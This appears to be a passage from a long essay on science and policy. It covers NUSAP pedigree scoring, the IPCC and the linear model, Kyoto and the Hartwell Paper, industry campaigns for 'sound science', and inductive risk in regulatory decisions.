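Two experts may give the same number different pedigree scores. In the TIMER workshop, van der Sluijs and colleagues did not ask for a consensus, because they thought disagreement was worth reporting. They drew "kite diagrams", which show the lowest and highest score on each criterion, and found that one expert's low score sometimes changed a diagram considerably.

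The best test of agreement between scorers comes from life cycle assessment, in which researchers add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, adapted the pedigree matrix for this work and tried it on the energy needed to make a kilogram of rye bread. Weidema (1998), in *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory*, then had seven people score the same ten datasets. They usually gave the same score, and most differences were between neighbouring scores. Fewer than 10 per cent of all scores differed in a way that affected the overall judgement of a dataset. Scoring took less than ten minutes per dataset.

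This is encouraging, but Weidema was testing a matrix he had helped to design, and its criteria are easier to apply than those in the paint study. Scorers can often look up things such as how old the data are and whether they come from the right region. Deciding whether a method is "reliable" or merely "acceptable" takes more judgement, so people would probably agree less often, and even complete agreement would not show that the scores were right.

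Averaging can also hide a low score. Sales of ship paint had a strength of 0.7, even though nobody had checked the figures against anything else, because high scores for data and method offset the zero for this missing check. Averaging also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4 and gives every criterion the same weight, without evidence for either choice. Analysts can avoid most of these problems by publishing all the scores or drawing attention to the lowest one.

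Funtowicz and Ravetz also wanted NUSAP to help lay people question official numbers, but it has done so less than they hoped. In the TIMER study, specialists did the scoring. A painter might have known more about how much thinner people use than an expert who was guessing.

Few governments outside the Netherlands have made much use of NUSAP. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, requires all its scientific assessments to address uncertainty, but its 2018 guidance includes NUSAP only as one of several methods assessors can choose. Even in the Netherlands, agencies can follow the Dutch guidance and still publish mainly statistical results. The Dutch energy research centre ECN (2005) used that guidance and expert judgement to quantify the sources of uncertainty in emission forecasts, then reported which targets the country was likely or unlikely to meet.

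Pedigree scores are more common in research on products and materials. *Compilation of an economy-wide material flow database for 14 stock-building materials*, for example, used an adapted matrix to score the sources of its data from 177 countries and help estimate how far the reported quantities might be off. Large life cycle databases likewise convert pedigree scores into wider error ranges. This makes calculation easier, but it expresses pedigree as spread, so a user who sees only the final range cannot tell whether it is wide because the quantity itself varies or because the data are poor.

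## Did the linear model misdirect climate policy?

The German sociologist Silke Beck argued in 2011 that the IPCC's design followed the linear model, and that this had drawn attention away from adaptation, meaning measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops that reduce the harm from climate change. Other critics thought a similar mistake had produced the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. They proposed an alternative in 2010, so we can compare their advice with what has happened since.

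### Why adaptation came late

The IPCC divides its work among three groups. The first assesses the physical science, the second the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and the third ways to limit emissions, known as mitigation. This order resembles Sarewitz's flowchart, since scientists establish that people are warming the planet before anyone considers what to do about it.

Beck thought the linear model explained why adaptation was marginal in the IPCC's work until its third assessment report in 2001. If adapting means responding to human-caused climate change, a government seems to need proof that humans are responsible, and then a forecast of the local effects, before it can begin. Yet a town that floods every few years would benefit from better drains whatever causes the rain. The damage also depends on who lives on the flood plain and whether they can afford to move.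 Beck and colleagues add that the IPCC's approach made adaptation look like a cost of failed mitigation.

There is also a political explanation. Many people who wanted to cut emissions feared that talk of adaptation would give governments an excuse not to. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was a kind of laziness. The fear had some basis. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner 2025) points out that some businesses and politicians preferred adaptation because mitigation demands more radical changes to the economy. Adaptation has since gone from a stigmatised idea to a central part of the debate, according to *What Adaptation Reveals About Global Climate Governance* (Anlar 2024). The IPCC kept the same three groups throughout, so its design may have delayed the change but did not prevent it.

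### The emails of 2009

Beck also thought the linear model had contributed to the backlash against the IPCC after the release of the East Anglia emails. Governments had told voters that the science justified their policies, so anyone who disliked the policies had a reason to attack the scientists. Raman and Pearce (2020), in *Learning the lessons of Climategate*, argue similarly that the emails became a scandal only because people expected a scientific consensus to justify climate policy on its own.

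In the most quoted email, Phil Jones, the director of the research unit, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was writing about tree rings, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. Some tree-ring records stopped matching measured temperatures after about 1960, so in a graph he had replaced the later part with thermometer readings. Critics wrongly took the email to mean that temperatures were falling. Muir Russell's inquiry called the graph misleading because it did not make the replacement clear.

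Early in 2010 journalists also reported that the IPCC's 2007 report had wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. The InterAcademy Council, an alliance of national science academies, then reviewed the IPCC's procedures. According to Beck and Siebenhüner in *Learning*, the council rejected the charge of deliberate manipulation but recommended fundamental changes to the IPCC's management. Member governments agreed to new rules on choosing authors, reviewing drafts and correcting errors. They could adopt only changes that all of them accepted, and they did little to open the process to the public.

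Beck and Mahony's *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* describes a longer pattern in which the IPCC responds to controversy by making its procedures more formal. More formal procedures are a reasonable way to prevent another glacier error, but they are less likely to satisfy someone whose real objection is to a carbon tax.

Surveys of Americans in 2008 and 2010 support part of Beck's account. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2012) found that the affair had weakened belief in global warming and trust in scientists, but that trust fell mainly among people with strongly individualistic or conservative views. It is much harder to say whether a different design would have protected the IPCC. Even if it had written more about adaptation, it would still have reported that burning coal is dangerous, giving coal companies a reason to attack it.

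### Governments on both sides of the line

In practice, governments and the IPCC influence each other. Pearce and Mahony (2023), in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, note that governments approve the outlines of its reports as well as the final content. When delegates go through a summary line by line, they argue most about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and usually want to delete phrases. But the summary must not contradict the full reports, which gives the scientists grounds to refuse.

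The sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), reject the usual history in which each IPCC report led to the next step in climate policy. They call it "far too simple" to say that the 1990 report produced the UN climate convention, the 1995 report the Kyoto Protocol, and the 2013–14 report the Paris Agreement.

The clearest example of influence in the opposite direction came in 2015, when governments meeting in Paris agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, then asked the IPCC how to do it. Researchers had published few studies on the question. Many of the scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Nobody had tried this on a large scale. Beck and Siebenhüner object that the economic models behind the scenarios handle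 technologies more easily than changes in behaviour, so the IPCC narrowed the choices while claiming to be neutral. However, one of the report's four illustrative scenarios kept energy demand low and did not involve burying carbon dioxide.

The IPCC's rule is that its reports should be "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC authors between October 2024 and January 2025, and most at first described the rule as self-evident. They thought it gave the reports legitimacy, but some also found it frustrating. In the early years, authors could believe that the evidence would be convincing enough to bring about action. After decades of rising emissions, some wanted permission to spell out what governments should do.

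The nine authors also described the IPCC as habitually cautious. It summarises many models and tends to leave out the most extreme results, so its reports may understate the danger. Some thought the IPCC's physical science group had finished its job and could stop. Nine people, most of them senior scientists from rich countries, cannot speak for thousands of contributors. But if they are right, the science that the linear model puts first is complete, and the action it was supposed to lead to has still not happened.

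### Wicked problems

Some critics say climate change is the wrong kind of problem for the linear model. They borrow an idea that Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, published in 1973 in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. The two Berkeley professors contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. A tame problem, such as solving an equation or identifying a chemical compound, may be very hard, but people know what they are looking for and when they have found it. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, of which these matter most for climate change:

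- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information people need depends on the solution they have in mind. Someone who sees climate change as pollution will measure emissions, while someone who sees it as a danger to the poor will study housing and incomes.
- It has no stopping rule. Researchers can always follow the causes and effects further, and they stop when they run out of time or money.
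- Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different values will rank them differently.
- There is no final test of a solution, because its consequences continue for decades.
- Every attempt counts. A government cannot build a national network of motorways as an experiment and then remove all its effects.
- Each wicked problem is a symptom of another. Emissions come from the demand for energy, which comes partly from how people have built their cities.

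If people cannot decide what they need to know until they have considered solutions, scientists cannot finish their part before politics begins.

In 2012 Kelly Levin and three other political scientists argued that four further features make climate change a "super wicked" problem: time is running out, the people trying to solve it are also causing it, no central authority can impose a solution, and governments put off action even when they know delay will be costly. They recommended policies that are hard to reverse and gain supporters over time. A subsidy for wind farms, for example, attracts companies and workers who will defend it.

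Critics have two main objections to the idea of wicked problems. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that the division between tame and wicked problems is misleading, because policy problems differ by degree and nearly all of them have some wicked features. Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf, who study public administration, warned that the label can paralyse officials. It can also give ministers an excuse not to attempt a solution, because it implies that none exists.

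Rittel and Webber did not treat a problem's wickedness as an excuse, since they held planners responsible for the consequences of their actions. The wicked part of the climate problem is mostly deciding who should give up what, and when. Other parts are fairly tame. Engineers can calculate how much carbon dioxide a coal-fired power station emits and what it would take to replace the station. There is even a stopping rule of sorts, because warming should roughly stop once people no longer add carbon dioxide to the air faster than they remove it.

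### The case against Kyoto

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States never ratified the treaty. *Time to ditch Kyoto* (Prins and Rayner, 2007), published in *Nature*, declared that the protocol had produced no demonstrable reductions in emissions and "was always the wrong tool". A longer version of the argument, *The Wrong Trousers*, takes its title from an animated film in which a pair of mechanical trousers carries off the man wearing them.

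Prins and Rayner thought diplomats had copied treaties that suited other problems, above all the Montreal Protocol on ozone. That agreement dealt with a small group of chemicals from a few companies, whereas fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy. Mongabay's *Kyoto Protocol is fatally flawed; replacement needed* (2007) reported that they wanted far more public spending on energy research, more help with adaptation, and policies that states and cities could try on a small scale.

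The comparison with ozone is fair, but it is less clear that the linear model was to blame. Diplomats reached Kyoto's 5 per cent target by bargaining rather than deriving it from climate science. The treaty's greatest weakness in the United States was also political. In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who had earlier obstructed the acid rain bills, co-sponsored the resolution. Better-designed science advice would not have removed his state's interest in coal.

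### The Hartwell Paper

In December 2009, governments meeting in Copenhagen failed to agree on a binding successor to Kyoto. Two months later, a group of academics and energy analysts met at Hartwell House in England to propose a different approach. *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010), whose 14 co-authors included Sarewitz and Pielke, called the Kyoto model "structurally flawed and doomed to fail" because it presented climate change as a problem that governments could solve, when it was a condition they could only manage.

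Prins and colleagues illustrated the mistake with a comparison from Pielke's *The Honest Broker*. When forecasters see a tornado coming, everybody wants to take cover, so the forecast is enough to decide what to do. Medical knowledge may inform a person's view of abortion but does not settle it, because people's values differ. Prins and colleagues thought scientists and politicians had treated climate policy like a tornado when it was more like abortion.

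Their own history of ozone shows a slight influence from the linear model. They credited the Ozone Trends Panel with a prominent role in forming the ozone treaty, but the panel reported only after governments had signed it.

Instead of making emissions cuts the overriding aim, Prins and colleagues proposed three goals:

1. Everyone should have secure, affordable energy. About 1.5 billion people then had no electricity.
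2. Economic development should not damage the natural systems people depend on. Governments could start with soot, which killed about 1.8 million people a year through indoor fires and also warmed the planet.
3. Societies should be able to cope with dangerous weather, whatever its cause.

The Hartwell Paper proposed lowering carbon emissions as a by-product of policies with other goals. It compared this indirect approach to the work of Capability Brown, an eighteenth-century landscape gardener whose winding drives took visitors past woods and lakes before they reached the house. France had already done something similar when it built nuclear power stations to make its energy supply more secure and ended up with much cleaner electricity.

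The plan for energy started from an equation named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

carbon emissions = population × (output ÷ population) × (energy ÷ output) × (carbon ÷ energy)

The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels out except carbon. It is useful because it shows that emissions can fall only if at least one of the four factors falls. Few governments will try to reduce their population or make people poorer, so the remaining options are to use less energy per dollar of output and to emit less carbon per unit of energy.

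Prins and colleagues cited a projection that world energy use would roughly triple by 2050. Halving emissions while energy use tripled would require carbon per unit of energy to fall to 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17 per cent of its present level, a cut of 83 per cent. (The paper gives 87 per cent, apparently a slip.) If energy use only doubled, the cut would still be 75 per cent. In both cases, most of the world's energy would have to come from sources that emit almost no carbon. Prins and colleagues concluded that unsubsidised clean energy had to become cheaper than fossil fuels.

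The Hartwell Paper proposed paying for the research and development with a carbon tax that would start low and rise slowly. The tax was mainly meant to raise money, whereas most economists recommend a carbon tax to discourage people from burning fossil fuels, which requires a fairly high rate. At $5 a tonne, for example, a tax on 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would bring in $150 billion.

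Columbia University's State of the Planet, in *When High Hopes Make Little Sense*, questioned whether even a low tax was politically realistic, because Americans' support for climate action faded when they heard it might raise taxes. It added that sharing the revenue between countries would require the kind of global institution the paper's authors distrusted, and warned that abandoning the UN process could cause delay. Japanese steel and car manufacturers had also helped to fund the project. One co-author worked for a steel company, and the paper presents the Japanese steel industry's voluntary efficiency measures as a model.

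### Did Kyoto cut emissions?

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period met their targets, nine of them by buying credits from others, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues. This is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because the former communist countries measured their cuts from 1990, just before much of their heavy industry collapsed.

Economists have tried to estimate what emissions would have been without the treaty, and they disagree:

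- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 per cent. But it did not reduce the emissions caused by what their people consumed, because they imported more goods whose production released carbon elsewhere.
- Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared major emitters with combinations of countries that had no targets but similar emissions beforehand. They found very little evidence of any effect.
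- Nada Maamoun (2019) used a related method and found a reduction of about 7 per cent.

Nobody can observe a world without Kyoto, so estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions depend on which countries are used to represent that world. Prins and Rayner therefore sounded more certain than the evidence now allows. But the countries with Kyoto commitments produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions, so even a 7 per cent cut in theirs would have lowered the global total by less than 2 per cent.

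### Paris, cheap solar power and rising emissions

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. This is much closer to what Prins and Rayner had wanted. Yet governments reached the agreement through the UN convention that the Hartwell Paper had described as finished, and they combined the national pledges with a global temperature limit. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Before Paris, such estimates were often closer to 4°C, but falling technology costs explain part of the difference. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

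The Kaya equation shows where progress has been made since the Hartwell meeting. The figures are rounded.

| Factor | Change in the world, 2010 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Population | +17% |
| Output per person | +34% |
| Energy per unit of output | −23% |
| Carbon per unit of energy | −5% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions from energy | +15% |

Multiplying the four factors (1.17 × 1.34 × 0.77 × 0.95) gives about 1.15, a rise in emissions of about 15 per cent. Prins and colleagues had placed most of their hopes on reducing carbon per unit of energy, which had hardly fallen. But energy use grew much more slowly than they expected. At that rate, it would rise by about 70 per cent over 40 years. The Global Carbon Project estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. These emissions had grown by less than 1 per cent a year over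 the previous decade, compared with about 3 per cent a year in the 2000s.

Prins and colleagues were right that cheap clean energy would matter a great deal. The average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. BloombergNEF found that the price of battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to $108 in 2025. But Germany and other countries created a market for solar power by guaranteeing high prices for it, and Chinese companies built enormous factories to supply that market, without money from a global carbon tax. Goksin Kavlak and two colleagues estimated in 2018 that larger factories, companies' own research and learning from experience accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. All three depended heavily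 on policies that expanded the market.

The Hartwell Paper had doubted that governments could keep up such subsidies for long enough. But it was partly right about the method, since it said governments should act as early customers for new technologies. It also recommended using the Montreal Protocol to control hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and governments agreed to do this in 2016.

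The indirect approach has had mixed results. The number of people without electricity has fallen to about 730 million, but many of the new connections, especially in India, were to grids that run mainly on coal, so expanding access did not automatically reduce carbon emissions.

Prins and colleagues also underrated regulation. They dismissed the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which limits emissions from power stations and factories and makes them hold tradable permits. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the scheme had prevented more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap for most of that time. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012. The government added a carbon tax for power companies and set a deadline for ending coal power, and the last coal-fired station closed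 in 2024. Governments of different parties kept to this course without waiting for clean energy to become cheaper everywhere.

The 2022 US climate law was close to the Hartwell strategy, because its supporters promised factories, jobs and lower energy bills, but no Republican voted for it. Texas, a Republican state, still generates more electricity from wind and solar power than any other state, because landowners and power companies profit from it whatever their views on the climate. Both Texas senators voted in 2025 to repeal much of the federal support for these sources.

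## Who benefits when certainty is demanded before regulation?

If policy has to wait for certain science, doubt becomes a reason to leave things as they are, which benefits whoever profits from the status quo. Tobacco companies recognized this early. A 1969 internal memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson includes the words "Doubt is our product". Opponents of environmental regulation later took the same approach under the slogan "sound science", demanding that regulators wait for a high standard of scientific proof.

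### A coalition with a hidden sponsor

In January 1993 the EPA concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and estimated that these cancers killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. That autumn the cigarette maker Philip Morris paid a public relations firm to launch The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which described itself as a grassroots watchdog.

APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) includes among its goals preparing a campaign "to assist Philip Morris with its issues nationally and in target states" and encouraging the public to question scientific studies. APCO advised starting outside Washington and New York to avoid "cynical reporters from major media", and offered three versions of the launch, costing from about $59,000 to about $91,000.

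Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"* quotes other internal documents. A Philip Morris strategist thought the EPA's credibility was "defeatable", but not on the issue of second-hand smoke alone. TASSC therefore also attacked the science behind rules on asbestos, dioxin and radon, and recruited supporters from companies such as Exxon and General Motors. Philip Morris budgeted $880,000 for TASSC in 1994. When a Denver radio station asked who was paying, TASSC's spokesman, a former governor of New Mexico, avoided the question. Rampton and Stauber are campaigning journalists, but APCO's own plan supports their account of TASSC's purpose.

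Philip Morris also tried to change what counts as adequate evidence. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy undermine unwelcome research* (2001) links the company to seminars on "good epidemiology" in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. One proposal was to disregard any association that less than doubled a person's risk. Studies typically found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 20 to 30 per cent higher risk of lung cancer, so this rule would have excluded that evidence however many studies agreed. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz concluded in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001) that the aim was to manipulate standards of proof. Epidemiologists have reason to be careful with small increases in risk because biased data can produce them, but a small increase in the risk of a common disease can still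 kill many people.

The history of dioxin, a by-product of burning waste and bleaching paper, shows how long demands for better science can last. Neff and Goldman (2005), in *Regulatory Parallels to Daubert*, recount that in 1984 the EPA called it the most potent synthetic carcinogen yet identified. The agency began a reassessment in 1991, partly because an industry press release said that experts at a conference had agreed dioxin was less harmful than people thought. Participants protested that they had not agreed to this. The EPA produced drafts in 1994, 2000 and 2003, and industry groups kept asking for more analysis and review. The agency finished the section on effects other than cancer in 2012 but never completed the one on cancer. Goldman had run the EPA's chemicals office for part of this period, and the paper perhaps makes the delay look more damaging than it was. The EPA regulated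 incinerators under other laws, and known American dioxin emissions fell by about 90 per cent between 1987 and 2000.

### The Luntz memo

Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised Republicans, applied the same idea to climate change in a strategy memo usually dated to 2002. He wrote that voters believed there was no scientific consensus on global warming, and that their views would change if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate. In the next lines, quoted by the Huffington Post, he warned that the scientific debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed". He also suggested telling voters that America should not commit to restrictive international agreements "until we learn more".

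In a 2006 interview for Frontline, *Frank Luntz*, Luntz confirmed that the passage was his. He said he had written it in the late 1990s, when the science was uncertain, and would not write it today. But the IPCC had already reported in 1995 that the evidence suggested a human influence on the climate, and Luntz's warning shows that he knew which way the debate was going. In *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), he told Senate Democrats about a wildfire that had come within a mile of his house and offered to help them find better language for climate action.

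Luntz's advice in the memo works only on people who accept the linear model. A voter who thinks a serious risk justifies action has no reason to change her mind when she hears that scientists are not certain. Luntz may also have overestimated the effect of a scientific consensus, since Većkalov and her collaborators found that telling people about it did not directly increase their support for public action.

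Officials in George W. Bush's White House also emphasised doubt. They made at least 294 edits to the government's plan for climate research, exaggerating the uncertainties or playing down the human role in warming.

### Rules about data

Congress passed the Data Quality Act in December 2000 as a short section of a long spending bill. It requires agencies to adopt guidelines on the quality and objectivity of the information they publish, and lets affected people ask for corrections. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official, helped draft it. Philip Morris had paid him an estimated $300,000 in 1992 to work against the EPA's report on second-hand smoke, according to Rampton and Stauber.

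Anyone can challenge a federal agency's data under the US Data Quality Act. In 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted errors in its data on the Florida panther after environmentalists filed a challenge. But Neff and Goldman cite a count by OMB Watch, a non-profit group, in which industry had brought 72 per cent of the challenges. Companies can afford more scientists and lawyers than health charities can.

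Wagner (2005) objected that such laws let interested parties judge individual studies, a job better left to the scientific community as a whole. A company can attack studies one at a time until the remaining evidence looks thin. Yet several imperfect studies may together make a strong case if they have different faults.

In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule against what its administrator, Scott Pruitt, called "secret science". It would have stopped the agency from basing major regulations on studies whose underlying data were not available for others to check. The final version, issued in January 2021, required staff to give such studies less weight when estimating how harm varies with the dose. Supporters thought people who pay for a regulation should be able to check the evidence for it. The editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals replied that researchers on many sound health studies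 cannot publish their data because they have promised participants confidentiality.

Independent researchers had already checked the Harvard Six Cities study, which was behind the fine-particle rules, by reanalyzing its confidential records. They largely confirmed the results, according to a 2000 report from the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and car makers fund jointly.

The rule lasted less than a month. The EPA had called it procedural so that it could take effect immediately, two weeks before President Biden took office. On 27 January a federal judge in Montana, Brian Morris, found that it was more than procedural because it determined how the agency would weigh evidence. He struck it down on 1 February at the new administration's request.

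### "Gold standard science"

President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). It lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including being reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must document uncertainties, weigh studies by their quality and, as far as practicable, publish the data and models behind influential findings. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise relevant. A senior appointee in each agency, usually a political one, oversees complaints and corrects information under the Data Quality Act's procedures.

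The order responds to a real problem. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments and got statistically significant results in 36 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. Two of the order's examples also have substance. A court did overturn restrictions on lobster fishing because officials had deliberately used a worst-case forecast for right whales, and climate researchers have criticised colleagues for presenting a scenario with extremely high coal use as the likely future. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, welcomed the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

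In *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (2025), Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the order a smokescreen for a political agenda. In *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, disputed the order's account of falling public trust, which had begun to recover after the pandemic.

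Many of the requirements resemble what the inventors of NUSAP wanted. The phrase "overly precautionary" is a problem because no experiment can show how much caution is too much. The order formally excludes the non-scientific parts of a decision, yet this clause gives appointees a say over a value judgement as if it were a matter of scientific quality.

### The endangerment finding

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant from vehicles if it "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*), a standard that does not require certainty. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases met this test, and federal limits on emissions from cars depended on that endangerment finding.

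When the EPA proposed in July 2025 to withdraw the 2009 endangerment finding, it relied partly on a draft report for the Energy Department. The report's five authors, who included John Christy, Roy Spencer and Judith Curry, argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed. More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal, and the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had strengthened. The Energy Department disbanded the group after environmental organisations sued over the way it had worked. A court found that the group had violated transparency laws, according to a motion quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, thinks the five were among the best people in the field.

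The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 but did not base it on their report. Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* explains that the agency relied on a new reading of the Clean Air Act, and Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* describes this as a strategy of arguing about legal authority instead of climate science. The strategy makes sense because doubt is a weak argument under a law that requires only a reasonable expectation of harm, as Reagan's officials had discovered with CFCs.

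Twenty-four states and a number of cities and counties challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 19 March, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). In April, states and environmental groups also asked the EPA to reconsider because it had added technical analysis after public comment closed. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained that the appeals court had still not scheduled arguments on the main issues by mid-August. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), Menton suspects that the challengers filed some motions mainly to gain a few months, and asks whether the court means to stall until a Democratic president could take office in 2029. If Menton is right about the motions, supporters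 of regulation can also use delay to their advantage.

Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will eliminate about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

### How likely must the harm be?

The philosopher Richard Rudner explained in 1953 why a demand for certainty cannot be neutral. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people need much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

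Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to ban a pesticide, and each possible mistake has a known cost:

| | The pesticide is harmful | The pesticide is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it | No mistake | False alarm: $100 million |
| Allow it | Missed hazard: $900 million | No mistake |

If *p* is the probability that the pesticide is harmful, allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × 900, and banning it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 100. The ban is better when

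*p* > 100 ÷ (100 + 900) = 10 per cent.

At a probability of 30 per cent, a ban has an expected cost of $70 million and allowing the pesticide one of $270 million. The regulator should ban it even though it is probably safe. To insist on a probability of 95 per cent is to treat a false alarm as 19 times worse than a missed hazard, because 19 ÷ (19 + 1) is 0.95. (This is different from the 95 per cent level in statistical tests, which does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true.)

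The calculation also shows how a high threshold can benefit a manufacturer. If the company would bear the whole $100 million cost of a false alarm but pay only $10 million in damages if the pesticide proved harmful, a ban would make sense for it only when the probability of harm exceeded 100 ÷ 110, or about 91 per cent. Its managers could sincerely think the evidence too weak while the neighbours of a sprayed field, who would bear most of the harm, thought it overwhelming.

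Waiting for more research is sometimes right. Suppose the $900 million of harm builds up at $50 million a year, and that farmers pay for a ban at the start, so lifting it later would save nothing. A $10 million study could settle the question in two years. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 + 10, or $40 million, which is less than the $70 million expected from an immediate ban. If the study takes four years, the expected costs are equal. A study that takes as long as the dioxin reassessment would cost more than an immediate ban, and an opponent who can keep extending it can delay the ban without winning the argument.

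All of this depends on putting a price on harm, which people dispute, as the economists who valued lives for the IPCC found out.

### The opposite rule

The precautionary principle reverses the demand for certainty. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out the argument Luntz recommended, but it does not specify how likely the damage must be. A stronger version, which scientists and activists drew up at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the pesticide example, that can push the threshold close to zero.

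The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation carries risks of its own. For example, if one pesticide is banned, farmers may switch to a more poisonous one.

Some alarms have also been false. Congress required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the labels in 2000. "Sound science" campaigners preferred the example of Alar, a chemical used on apples, which its maker withdrew in 1989 after a television programme caused a panic. That case is less clear. The EPA estimated the risk at about a tenth of the figure environmentalists had publicised, but Neff and Goldman point out that the agency still classed Alar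 as a probable carcinogen. A false alarm also does not prove that the original decision was unreasonable, because a regulator who acts on a 30 per cent probability of harm should expect to be wrong most of the time.

### Is proof the wrong thing to ask for?

In 2004 Oreskes argued that both sides in these disputes misunderstand what science can provide. Opponents of regulation complain that a danger is unproven, and many scientists respond by trying to prove it. Outside trivial cases, she wrote, science does not produce logically indisputable proof, but at best a robust consensus among experts that remains open to revision. She thought scientists could help by giving informed opinions on the likely consequences of acting or not acting, and by monitoring what happens afterwards.

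Pointing to scientific consensus is a good answer to someone who demands absolute proof. It is less convincing to someone who wants stronger evidence, because consensus also varies in strength, and people still have to decide how strong it must be to justify regulation.

Defenders of the value-free ideal, which holds that scientists should keep moral and political values out of the assessment of evidence, want politicians to make that decision. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists can avoid Rudner's problem by hedging. A toxicologist can report that the probability of harm from the pesticide lies between 20 and 40 per cent, or only that the data do not rule out harm, without declaring the pesticide harmful or safe. If she hedges enough, her report is beyond reasonable doubt, and a minister can apply whatever threshold voters will accept.

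Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, thinks values enter too early for this to work, because scientists' choices in interpreting evidence already affect the probability a minister sees. In one of her examples, pathologists examined a set of rat liver slides from a dioxin experiment three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who feared missing a hazard more than raising a false alarm had a reason to count them as cancerous.

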